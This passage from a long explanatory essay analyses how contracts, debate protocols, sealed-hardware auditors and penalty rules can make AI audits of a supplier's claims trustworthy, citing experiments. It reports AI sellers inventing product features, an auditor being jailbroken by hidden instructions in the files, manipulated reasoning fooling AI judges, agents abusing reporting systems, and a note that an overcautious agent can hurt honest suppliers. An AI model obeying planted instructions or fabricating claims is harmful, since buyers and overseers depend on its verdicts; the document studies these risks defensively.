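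*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive, and the prover loses, or picks a subclaim at random using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If the prover is lying, the debate stays on a false claim in each round with probability at least 1/ρ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and about 190 repetitions raise that chance to 95%. If each claim had 99 subclaims, searching every branch would mean checking almost a million endpoints. The guarantee also holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better, so the need for stable arguments is probably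 not specific to this design.

The assumption that both debaters know roughly the same things is less realistic for the valve contract. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving says that a stronger or very different model acting as the prover could make arguments that its opponent can't defend against. A supplier that buried the calibration report knows where it is, but the buyer's AI doesn't. The contract can narrow this gap by giving the auditor the same indexes and search tools the supplier's staff use. In the same discussion, Barnes says she doesn't think the protocol solves the examples in her original post.

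Brown-Cohen and colleagues redefined stability to correct an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their paper. Their bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

It is also unclear whether training would lead AI systems to the honest equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, the provers' rewards didn't reliably improve, and the subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not think these results refute the theory. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not test arguments with deliberately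 hidden flaws.

### Rules for presenting evidence

The buyer can make the supplier responsible for clarity through a contract that treats any claim as unproven if the auditor can't confirm it within a fixed computing budget. Suppose that, without this rule, the auditor approves whatever it can't fault, so a supplier that skipped tests is always caught if its files are clear but passes 80% of the time if they are tangled. Under the rule, tangled files would not help the supplier pass, and nobody would have to decide whether it tangled them on purpose.

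This rule also rejects honest suppliers with untidy archives. If tidying costs $20,000, a supplier that earns $100,000 from the deal will pay for it, but one that earns $10,000 will drop out. AI tools should reduce this cost, since a model that can audit an archive can probably help organise it.

A dishonest supplier would respond with a file that is clear but one-sided. It could summarise 1,000 test logs and leave the calibration report among the purchasing papers, where the auditor has no reason to look. The burden must therefore also cover unfavourable evidence. The supplier could sign a list of every document that affects each claim, and that list would be false if it left out the calibration report. Honest suppliers will also miss documents, so they should be able to correct the list before the verdict without a penalty.

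Limiting the number of exhibits lets an AI auditor check them in combination. Twenty exhibits form only 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which the auditor can easily examine. But the supplier might then pack thousands of pages into one exhibit, so the limit should apply to words. Even an honest supplier can't prove 1,000 tests with 20 exhibits, so the auditor should still draw its own sample from the full sealed record.

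The contract can also require claims in a fixed, checkable form. The supplier would fill in one row per batch, with the gauge's serial number, the measured pressure and the calibration error. The auditor then finds the gauge problem by subtracting 6 from 103. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar idea to a person deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. The person relies only on the results of checks, each of which has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is 20% and the checks err independently, a false claim passes all five of five checks about 0.03% of the time, however persuasive the surrounding text is.

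The supplier's best response is to exploit whatever the form leaves out. If the form has no column for temperature, the supplier could use cold water to test valves that will carry hot steam. The auditor therefore needs the right to ask for more columns, and the buyer should revise the form as it discovers evasions. Experiments covered later test how well fixed-form claims work and whether training can make AI systems explain themselves more clearly.

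### Questions and opposing parties

No form can anticipate every evasion, so the auditor should also be able to ask questions. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study how a weak but trusted verifier could learn to question stronger, untrusted provers. They want protocols in which true claims usually pass and false claims usually fail, whatever the prover does. If the prover sends only one message, the verifier can in theory check claims that have short proofs. Repeated questions let it check a much larger class of claims, and a second prover enlarges the class further, because the verifier can cross-check the two provers' answers. In the valve case, the auditor could separately question the testing and purchasing departments' AI agents about the same gauge.

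Training a good questioner is harder than this suggests. Hammond and Adam-Day show that an equilibrium of a single-message game isn't necessarily a valid proof system. They also distinguish average error from worst-case error. A verifier with 99% average accuracy could still fail on every file of one rare kind, and a dishonest supplier that discovers this will submit that kind of file.

Barnes and Christiano suggest a form of cross-examination that works only with AI systems. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the judge's side saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the rest of the debate. A debater that relies on vague wording must commit to one meaning early or risk contradicting itself. A supplier could respond by using an agent that has very little information and answers "I don't know", but under the burden of clarity the supplier's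 claims would remain unproven.

The buyer could also add an opposing party with its own AI. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between informed parties can protect a decision-maker who isn't sceptical enough to draw conclusions from silence. This requires that, for every wrong decision, some party prefers the right one and can prove the relevant facts. Here, a rival supplier wants to produce the calibration report if the buyer's estimate is too high, and the supplier wants to correct the estimate if it is too low.

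However, their result assumes that the opponent has the relevant facts and can present them clearly. A supplier can try to exhaust its opponent with documents that cost almost nothing to produce. It can also bribe a rival to stay quiet, perhaps by agreeing not to compete for another contract. An AI opponent that the buyer hires and pays for each proven defect is harder to bribe, but it may raise hundreds of weak objections, which would be another form of obfuscation. A fee for failed objections discourages weak ones. If a successful objection earns $20,000 and a failed one costs $2,000, the opponent gains on average by raising any objection with more than a 9% chance of success. With a fee of $20,000, the chance must exceed 50%. Barnes and Christiano use a similar rule, in which a debater gives up part of its score to choose which claim the debate examines next.

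An opponent must also see the evidence, which threatens the supplier's secrets. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result about hiding a prover's evidence to debate, in a model where the parties can consult an outside source of answers. Its definition of privacy requires that the evidence stay hidden from the opponent and the verifier together, since the two might cooperate. A trusted execution environment, which is a sealed processor, may offer a practical workaround. The opposing AI would read the files inside it, and only the verdict would leave. The supplier would then depend on the security of the hardware.

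### Paying for information

Another approach is to reward parties for how much information their reports convey. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, do this without knowing the right answer. An AI scorer sees two reports and judges whether they describe the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs it recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus one.

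Suppose the supplier's AI and an independent AI both summarise the same test files, and the scorer recognises 80% of matching pairs and rejects 90% of mismatched ones. The score is 0.7. If the supplier writes vague summaries and the scorer recognises only 55% of matching pairs, the score falls to 0.45. The theory relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem implying that distorting a message can't increase the information it carries about something else. The supplier therefore can't raise its expected score by garbling what it knows.

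Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover every strategy. Both parties could add the same useless details, such as the contract number, which would help the scorer match their reports without telling the buyer anything. In Robertson and Koyejo's tests under attack, the method ranked a faithful pair above a problematic one 70–77% of the time. AI judges that assessed quality directly did so 54–67% of the time, where 50% is chance. The method is still too unreliable to justify a large penalty.

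A bigger problem for the valve contract is that the score measures information in general, so omitting one failed test out of a thousand tests barely lowers it. Even if vagueness cost it $25,000, the supplier would accept that loss to gain $600,000. This kind of payment is probably better suited to reviewers with no stake in the verdict.

Paid reviewers can also manipulate the evaluation of their own work. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes "settlement factorization", under which a report may influence the buyer's decision, but the evidence that determines its author's payment must come from elsewhere. For example, the buyer could use a reviewer's report to decide whether to accept the valves, then pay the reviewer according to how many fail in service over the next year.

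The separation is rarely perfect, and Della Penna calculates how much leakage it can survive. Truthful reporting remains the best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more the reviewer earns by being truthful under an ideal evaluation, and D is its own interest in the decision. L measures how strongly its payment depends on the evaluation, and ε is how far its report can shift the probabilities of different evaluations. If γ = $20,000, L = $100,000 and ε = 5%, leakage reduces the incentive to be truthful from $20,000 to $10,000, so the reviewer still does better by being truthful as long as D is below $10,000.

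If D is $50,000, the buyer can multiply the payments by six. Then γ is $120,000 and leakage uses up $60,000, leaving $60,000, which is more than D. But if ε is 10%, leakage uses up all of γ however large the payments are. Larger payments can therefore overcome a conflict of interest but not a captured evaluator. Random independent audits reduce ε in proportion to how often they replace the normal evaluation. The method doesn't prevent collusion, and a supplier with $600,000 at stake would need a far larger deferred payment than most reviewers would.

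### Disputed interpretations

All these rules work best when a claim has a definite answer. Suppose the supplier tested five valves from each batch of 200, and the contract says only that it must "pressure-test every batch". The supplier's AI could write a long, plausible argument that five is enough. If the auditor accepts it and reports "true", the buyer will treat a debatable reading of the contract as a verified fact.

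A critic of Forethought's monitoring sketch raised this objection more generally. Many agreements depend on intentions, commitments and whether an action counts as compliance or evasion, which cameras can't settle. As AI models make plausible accounts easy to produce, a monitoring system might lend authority to whichever account best fits its expected format. Forethought replied that a capable system can draw inferences from what cameras show, and that it mainly had in mind agreements that don't depend on matters so hard to observe. It also thinks that faking a whole world for a system that can explore and run consistency checks would be much harder than fooling one that only reads what it receives.

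The reply is convincing for physical facts, because an auditor that inspects the rig, the scrapped valves and the electricity meter can test the supplier's account in ways that a reader of documents can't. But the reply answers the rest of the objection mainly by narrowing what the technology is for, and parties often don't discover that a term is ambiguous until they disagree about it.

The auditor can reduce the danger by separating facts from interpretation. It could report that the supplier tested five valves per batch and that the contract doesn't specify how many it should have tested. It could also consider the best case for each reading of the contract, try both orders, and report a dispute if the order changes its verdict. A supplier might then invent ambiguities to avoid an unfavourable verdict, so the contract should define its main terms and specify who decides the remaining disputes.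 Defining terms is harder in a treaty that bans military uses of civilian AI, because states may have left "military" vague to reach agreement.

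## Prototypes of confidential AI auditors

A supplier can usually justify refusing an audit by saying that its files contain trade secrets, and the buyer can't tell whether it is protecting those secrets or hiding skipped tests. Suppliers with valuable secrets therefore provide cover for those that skipped tests, just as suppliers without logs do in Dye's model. If a quarter of suppliers have secrets too valuable to show anyone, regardless of how much they tested, suppliers that tested less than 33% of their batches can refuse audits too.

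An auditor that reads everything, reports only a verdict and provably deletes the rest removes most of this cover. If only 1% of suppliers still have a genuine reason to refuse, the buyer's estimate for a supplier that refuses falls from 33% to 9%, and unravelling leads most of the others to disclose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that inspectors could presume that an uncooperative state is breaking the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Such a rule is much easier to defend when no state can cite secrecy as a reason to refuse, but that depends on whether the auditor keeps secrets.

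### How an auditor can prove that it forgets

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study games in which a player can commit to forgetting something and the other players can see that it has done so. In one example, a seller meets the same customer on two days, and the customer is willing to pay up to some fixed amount between $0 and $100 each day. A seller that remembers the first day charges $60 on the second if the customer bought on the first, and $30 otherwise. Customers foresee this, so even at a first-day price of $30, only those willing to pay at least $60 buy that day, and the seller averages $45 over the two days. A seller that forgets charges $50 each day and averages $50 over the two days.

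The valve buyer could benefit in a similar way. The supplier has less reason to resist the audit if the buyer can't use what the auditor learned about the supplier's costs when negotiating next year's prices.

A trusted execution environment lets outsiders check that a program will not keep the files it is given. When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The buyer and the supplier, who have both already read the code, each compare the signed fingerprint with their own copy. This process is called remote attestation. The supplier then encrypts its files so that only this program can open them. If the code contains no instruction to save or send the files, they should disappear when the program shuts down.

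Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection slowed AI chips by no more than 7%. But they also list attacks in which researchers extracted secrets by timing a processor's operations or observing which parts of memory a program used.

### Agentic Witnessing

*Agentic Witnessing* describes a complete audit of this kind. In the valve case, it would work as follows:

1. The supplier limits the session to, say, 40 questions from the buyer and 50 file requests by the auditor for each question.
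2. Before the questions begin, the supplier sends the auditor a signed list with a fingerprint of every file.
3. The buyer's AI agent breaks a broad question ("did the supplier keep to the testing clause?") into narrow ones. For each of these, the auditor searches and reads the files until it can answer true, false, unsure or error.
4. The auditor and the supplier add every request and reply to a running fingerprint of the conversation, which both of them sign.
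5. The buyer receives the signed verdicts. It also receives the auditor's reasoning and the full transcript, but in an encrypted form that only the supplier can open.

The auditor stops if a file doesn't match its fingerprint on the list. It can also stop if it finds a file that the supplier left out of earlier search results.

An answer with four possible values carries at most 2 bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to copy an AI model or a 256-bit encryption key. But many business secrets are much shorter, and ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find a price among 1,024 possibilities. As an extension, *Agentic Witnessing* suggests letting the supplier approve each question first, but the supplier could then veto any question that leads to bad records.

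The design tries to deter the supplier from planting hidden instructions for the auditor, but does not prevent it. Any instruction the auditor reads becomes part of a transcript that the supplier has signed. But only the supplier can open the transcript, and a successful jailbreak produces a clean verdict, which gives the buyer no reason to go to court and demand the key. The buyer can ask the auditor whether the files contain hidden instructions, but an auditor that has already obeyed them may well answer "false".

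The contract could fix much of this by requiring the supplier to keep its files and submit them to a stronger sealed auditor a year or two later. The original fingerprints would reveal any substitution, and the buyer still wouldn't see the files. Without a clause like this, the chance of detecting a successful jailbreak may be close to zero.

#### What the tests found

In its main test, the prototype audited public code that accompanied 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. It answered five questions about each codebase. The first two were whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. The other three covered completeness and testing, overall quality, and cryptography. When given the right paper, the prototype answered yes to the first question for 18 codebases and to the second for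 19. When given a randomly chosen wrong paper, it answered no to both every time.

The other three answers were less reliable. They shouldn't depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 changed when the paper did. If the valve auditor were this inconsistent, an honest supplier could fail by chance, and a dishonest one could keep asking for another audit until it passed. The parties should therefore agree in advance how many times the auditor will run and how to combine the results.

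A coding tool with full access to the files disagreed with the prototype on 11 of 105 answers, though never on the first two questions. This check is fairly weak because the tool used the same AI model and had the prototype's answers, but it still found some serious mistakes. In one case, the prototype had judged the code complete and tested, while the tool found that the source files were empty skeletons.

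Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 narrow questions, so a buyer with five broad questions may need to ask more than 40 narrow ones. More importantly, none of these tests involved an owner trying to deceive the auditor.

#### Whom the parties must still trust

The test computer had no suitable sealed hardware, so software imitated it. The auditor also sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which runs on Google's servers, so the owner of the files would have to trust Google with parts of them. The sealed processor can prove to the buyer which auditing program ran, but not which remote model answered it.

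The alternative is to run a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download) inside the sealed area. This keeps all data inside, but the model is less capable, and the supplier can practise attacks on its own copy. *Agentic Witnessing* predicts that AI companies will soon offer their best models on sealed hardware, which would ease this trade-off. Both parties would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

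### NDAI agreements

AI agents in a sealed environment can also negotiate a deal. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply this to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified: an investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but an investor that has seen it no longer needs to pay. (The name adds "AI" to "NDA", a non-disclosure agreement.)

Suppose an invention is worth $1,000,000 with the investor's help and $200,000 without it. If the investor could copy whatever it saw, the inventor would reveal nothing and earn only $200,000. In the NDAI model, each side sends an agent into the sealed environment. The inventor's agent reveals everything, and the two agents split the extra $800,000 equally, so the investor pays $600,000 and gains $400,000. The environment releases the invention and the payment together if the agents reach a deal, and deletes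 everything if they don't.

The inventor does best to disclose everything as long as the invention isn't valuable enough to make breaking into the hardware worth the risk of a penalty. The parties can safely share more valuable inventions by splitting the secret among sealed environments from several providers, so that a thief would need several providers to collude. An inventor whose secret is still too valuable to disclose in full reveals only as much as the hardware can protect.

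Stephenson and colleagues prefer this to cryptographic proofs of selected properties, because a buyer might not know which properties to ask about. For example, a buyer with proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. By the same reasoning, an auditor that can read all of the valve supplier's files is preferable to a proof about one plant.

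#### Mistakes by the agents

Real agents will sometimes offer the wrong price. Suppose inventions are worth anything up to $1,000,000, the right price is 60% of the value, and the investor's agent makes random errors in either direction. The inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low, so only overpayments go through. With perfect offers, the investor would gain $200,000 on an average invention. Errors of up to $400,000 produce an average overpayment of $200,000, which cancels this gain. Stephenson and colleagues calculate that if the agent's budget is capped, errors can reach $600,000 before the investor stops profiting.

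The cap protects the investor less if the errors aren't random. Suppose the cap is $600,000 and the inventor can jailbreak the investor's agent into paying that much every time. The average invention is worth $500,000, so the investor loses an average of $100,000 per deal. A cap still limits the damage from any one deal, and the valve buyer could use one too, for example by limiting how much it pays based on a single verdict.

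#### Whether agents recognise a safe environment

The inventor's agent must also be willing to reveal details of the invention. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this by having ten language models play the inventor's agent in 2,000 simulated negotiations. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt did not claim that the environment was sealed and 0.45 when it did. It rose only to 0.47 when a security check also passed, but fell to 0.09 when the check failed.

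The models therefore reacted strongly to a warning but gave little weight to proof of safety. An unsupported claim worked almost as well as a successful check, so a dishonest investor could get much of the check's benefit by lying. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. After a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed far more (0.64, up from 0.24), while GPT-4o's score fell by 0.53.

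An overly cautious agent could hurt an honest valve supplier, because the buyer would read the agent's silence as bad news. But the "check" in this experiment was just a tool that returned true or false. In practice, ordinary software can verify the processor's signature and release the files only if it is valid, so the supplier doesn't have to leave this decision to a language model.

### What zero-knowledge proofs can and cannot do

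A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers can already construct such proofs for ordinary computations on private data, so a supplier could prove that every pressure in an encrypted log exceeds 100 bar. But some checks also need outside answers, such as an engineer's judgment or a laboratory measurement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proves that no method can keep the evidence private for all such checks, even if the buyer does much more work than the check requires.

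Suppose the supplier claims to have a secret alloy that passes every test at an outside laboratory. A bluffer could pick a recipe at random and send the same messages as an honest supplier whose recipe had passed. Only the laboratory's answers about that recipe would differ, so the buyer has to ask about the recipe to expose the bluff, which means learning what it is. The proof treats the results for different recipes as independent and random, so it doesn't rule out private methods for particular checks with more structure.

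Privacy becomes possible again if the laboratory signs each result together with the recipe it tested. The supplier can then prove, without showing the recipe, that it holds a signed pass for every test, and the buyer can check the proof quickly. The laboratory still sees the recipe, and everyone must trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results. If the outside source is a database or an AI model, trusted hardware could sign the results.

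### States that distrust each other's hardware

Two rival states may not agree on any chip manufacturer to trust. If one state's companies made the chips, the other may suspect a hidden way in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, considers how states could nevertheless verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It identifies six largely independent layers of verification:

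| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they run for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and current versions are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Inspectors probably need trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
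| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in staff accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Third parties can't easily check it |

The network taps and sensors don't require either state to trust the chips under inspection. Both states would examine the monitoring devices before installation. They would also jointly guard a small cluster of computers that could take in large amounts of secret data but release only a short result, such as "compliant". This would work like a sealed auditor, except that the states would rely on guards and inspections instead of trusting one manufacturer.

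If three layers of verification each had a 40% chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, together they would detect it 78% of the time. But a state that wants to cheat will look for the easiest route. It could misreport what its known data centres do, use them for undeclared work, or build a hidden one. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching the misreporting but only a 20% chance of catching the hidden data centre, the treaty's detection probability would be closer to 20%.

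According to the working paper, determined states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation. In a more modest trial, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, have already used sealed hardware to run confidential safety tests. They presumably had much less reason to suspect the chips than rival states would.

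### What sealed auditors cannot check

These sealed designs show at most which program ran on which data, not whether the data are true or complete. A forged test certificate has a fingerprint just as a genuine one does. In *Agentic Witnessing*, the supplier draws up the list of files, so it can remove repair tickets before the audit begins and every later check will still succeed.

In the RAND framework, inspectors must verify what a state declares and, as a separate task, look for undeclared computing. A sealed test of declared data cannot find undeclared computing. The valve buyer likewise still needs evidence from outside the supplier's archive.

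Signatures could at least make the test logs harder to falsify. If the gauge immediately signed and numbered each reading, the supplier could no longer alter or remove a bad one unnoticed. However, the supplier could still connect the gauge to the same good valve 1,000 times. To prevent that, someone the supplier doesn't control has to confirm that the valves on the test rig are the ones in the shipment.

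## Experiments on penalties, reputation and false evidence

A sealed auditor can't stop a supplier from giving it false readings, so the buyer still relies on penalties and repeat checks to deter forgery. The theory predicts how well these deterrents work when everyone calculates correctly. Researchers have tested parts of the theory on people in a laboratory, on Indian factories and their auditors, and on language models.

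### Laboratory inspection games

In the inspection game, a heavier penalty should lead inspectors to check less and leave the number of violations unchanged. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) tested this prediction with 196 people, and *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) gives the details.

Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectors, and the other half could steal from one another. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one person and received 10 for catching a theft. Each of the two experiments had 15 rounds with a fine of 6 points for theft and 15 with a fine of 25. One experiment started with the low fine and the other with the high fine, so practice alone couldn't explain the results.

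With these payoffs, the theft rate should stay at 50% (5/10) whatever the fine, while the inspection rate should fall from 83% (5/6) to 20% (5/25) as the fine rises. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

| | Theory | Fine raised halfway | Fine lowered halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, fine of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, fine of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, fine of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
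| Inspection, fine of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors did check less when the fine was high, but they cut back much less than the theory predicts, and theft fell as well.

The thieves' choices don't fit a simple calculation of profit either. At the inspection rates in the table, a theft earned 1 to 2 points on average when the fine was 6, yet participants often didn't steal. When the fine was 25, a theft lost about 3 to 9 points on average, yet they stole between a third and half of the time. A penalty that only just satisfies the deterrence condition may still fail to prevent many violations. A firm with lawyers and accountants probably calculates better than a laboratory participant, but a buyer would still be wise to set the penalty well above the minimum.

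Rauhut and Junker also simulated players who learn from experience. Players who made no random errors matched the theory on average, so heavier fines reduced inspection but not crime. The simulation resembled the human results when random noise made up about half of each decision. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people calculate imperfectly, but they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

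If they are right, automation could make the paradox reappear. A human manager may keep checking out of habit after the checks stop finding anything, whereas a program that adjusts the checking rate to minimise costs would cut it promptly. A buyer that automates its audits therefore has more reason to commit to a fixed rate. With more practice, people might also behave more as the theory predicts, since Rauhut found that they learn slowly in this game and each fine applied for only 15 rounds.

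The theory also predicts that paying inspectors more for each catch will reduce crime without changing how often they inspect. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 people. Crime fell as predicted, but inspections rose. This suggests that rewarding inspectors for catching forgeries can deter forgery, although the experiment didn't test Andreozzi's warning about an inspector that sets its checking rate first and profits from leaving some crime to catch.

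### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit yearly audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The formal penalties for cheating were severe, since the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate and void its reports on other plants. But auditors had very little oversight, so a false report was unlikely to be detected. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors invented some of the readings.

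Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
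- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that they might. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but by the colleges' measurements only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

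The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research centre that runs randomised trials of public policies. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, so plants had reason to fear an accurate report.

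Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The accuracy bonus alone can't explain the change either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than not measuring at all. Falling from the top pay group to the bottom one cost only 17,500 rupees, so an auditor that cared only about this year's fee would still have made more money by inventing its readings. The rest of the effect may have come from the fear of losing future work, or from no longer having to please the plant to be hired again. The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't separate their effects, although Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped.

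The result fits the theory of committed checking, because the 20% rate didn't fall as auditors became more honest. It also shows the risk of letting the valve supplier choose its own AI auditor. The supplier could try several models or settings and hire the most lenient one, and firms that sell AI audits would learn that leniency wins customers. The buyer, or a body that both sides trust, should therefore choose the auditor and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict.

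The repeat checks may be harder to replicate. In Gujarat, a second team could take its own sample from the same chimney. An equivalent check on the supplier would retest some valves from the shipment instead of rereading the supplier's logs.

False reports continued even with these checks. Under the new rules, 39% of particulate reports fell just below the legal limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' measurements. The regulator nevertheless extended the reforms across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL, and now uses software to assign auditors at random so that officials can't influence the choice.

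### AI agents that report one another

A buyer could also let rival suppliers' AI agents report violations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested several rules for handling such reports in three 15-round simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery. Half of the agents were meant to follow the rules, and the other half were "bad" agents. Some of the bad agents were models trained on bad advice and insecure code, and others had prompts that told them to win aggressively or, in some versions, to abuse the reporting system.

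Under the simplest rule, one report was enough to remove an agent, and bad agents used this to eliminate competitors. In the social media and chatbot simulations, agents trained on bad data got compliant agents removed almost as fast as the bad ones, although their training didn't involve reporting.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other rules. They scored each rule by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than chance. The table gives two of the chatbot results and each rule's worst result across 12 settings.

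| Rule | Chatbots trained on bad data | Chatbots told to abuse reports | Worst of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Remove only if an AI verifier confirms the report | 1.89 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Also remove the reporter if the verifier rejects the report | 0.72 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| Verify, and give less weight to reporters with poor records | 1.41 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
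| The same, with growing penalties for repeated false reports | 2.39 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

Verification did better than the simplest rule in all 12 settings. But a bad agent lost nothing when the verifier rejected its report, so it could file another in the next round.

The rule of removing false reporters worked very well when bad agents filed many false reports. When they filed fewer, the rule did more harm, because compliant agents also made mistakes and the small model used as a verifier sometimes rejected correct reports. False alarms also weaken a penalty in theory. In one social media setting, removing false reporters caught as many violators as the rule with growing penalties but removed about twice as many compliant agents.

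The rule with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. At its best, this approach removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest rule while catching the same share of violators. It gives each reporter a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2),

where v is the number of reports that the verifier confirmed and f the number it rejected. A new reporter starts at 2/3, and below that level its report can't trigger a check unless other agents report the same target. If the penalty didn't grow and each false report counted only as much as a true one, an agent that filed 300 reports could make 100 of them false and stay at 2/3. With growing penalties, it could make only about nine of them false.

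The formula never discounts old mistakes, which is a drawback in a long-running market. An honest reporter that is wrong 5% of the time falls below its starting reputation after about 120 reports, and one that is wrong 1% of the time does so after about 3,300. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but a buyer that used the rule for years would have to stop counting mistakes once they reached a certain age.

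The scores show which agents each rule removed, but not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better, so they are evidence about exclusion more than about deterrence. The results also depend on another language model's judgments of which agents had really broken the rules. A more expensive model agreed with those judgments on 81–89% of agents.

Ye and Steinhardt also didn't test agents that attack the verifier. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that manipulated records of an agent's reasoning could raise AI judges' false approvals by up to 90%, and that defences reduced the increase but didn't eliminate it. Such an attack weakens deterrence because a fooled verifier approves the claim and also fails to report the attacker. A rule that punishes reporters could make this worse, because an honest agent that reported the attack would lose reputation or be removed.

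### A marketplace that sees only complaints

Sometimes nobody can verify a claim, and the relying party can judge it only by complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which 30 AI sellers wrote product listings. The marketplace's only information about whether a listing was true was the number of buyers who complained, and some satisfied buyers complained by mistake.

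Despite instructions to be honest, the four models tested invented product features in 63–80% of listings when under pressure to beat competitors. AI buyers offered little protection, since they preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one at least 80% of the time.

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation by

c(1 + 3.6r) × max(0, D − 0.075).

Here D is the seller's complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. About 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so the penalty applies only to complaint rates above 7.5%. The penalty also grows with reputation, on the assumption that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely and complain less often when those claims are false. For the same excess of complaints, a seller with a reputation of 1 loses 4.6 times as much as one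 with a reputation of 0. The figure of 3.6 in the formula comes from this assumption about buyers, and a real marketplace would have to measure it.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89–96% under five other penalty rules, including a version without the 7.5% allowance. The new rule also produced the best overall results for all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' losses.

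The allowance would have to be larger for small sellers. An honest seller with 100 sales and a 5% rate of mistaken complaints has about a 13% chance of exceeding 7.5% by luck, while one with 1,000 sales has a chance close to zero. But a larger allowance leaves more room for small lies, much as in Kartik's model.

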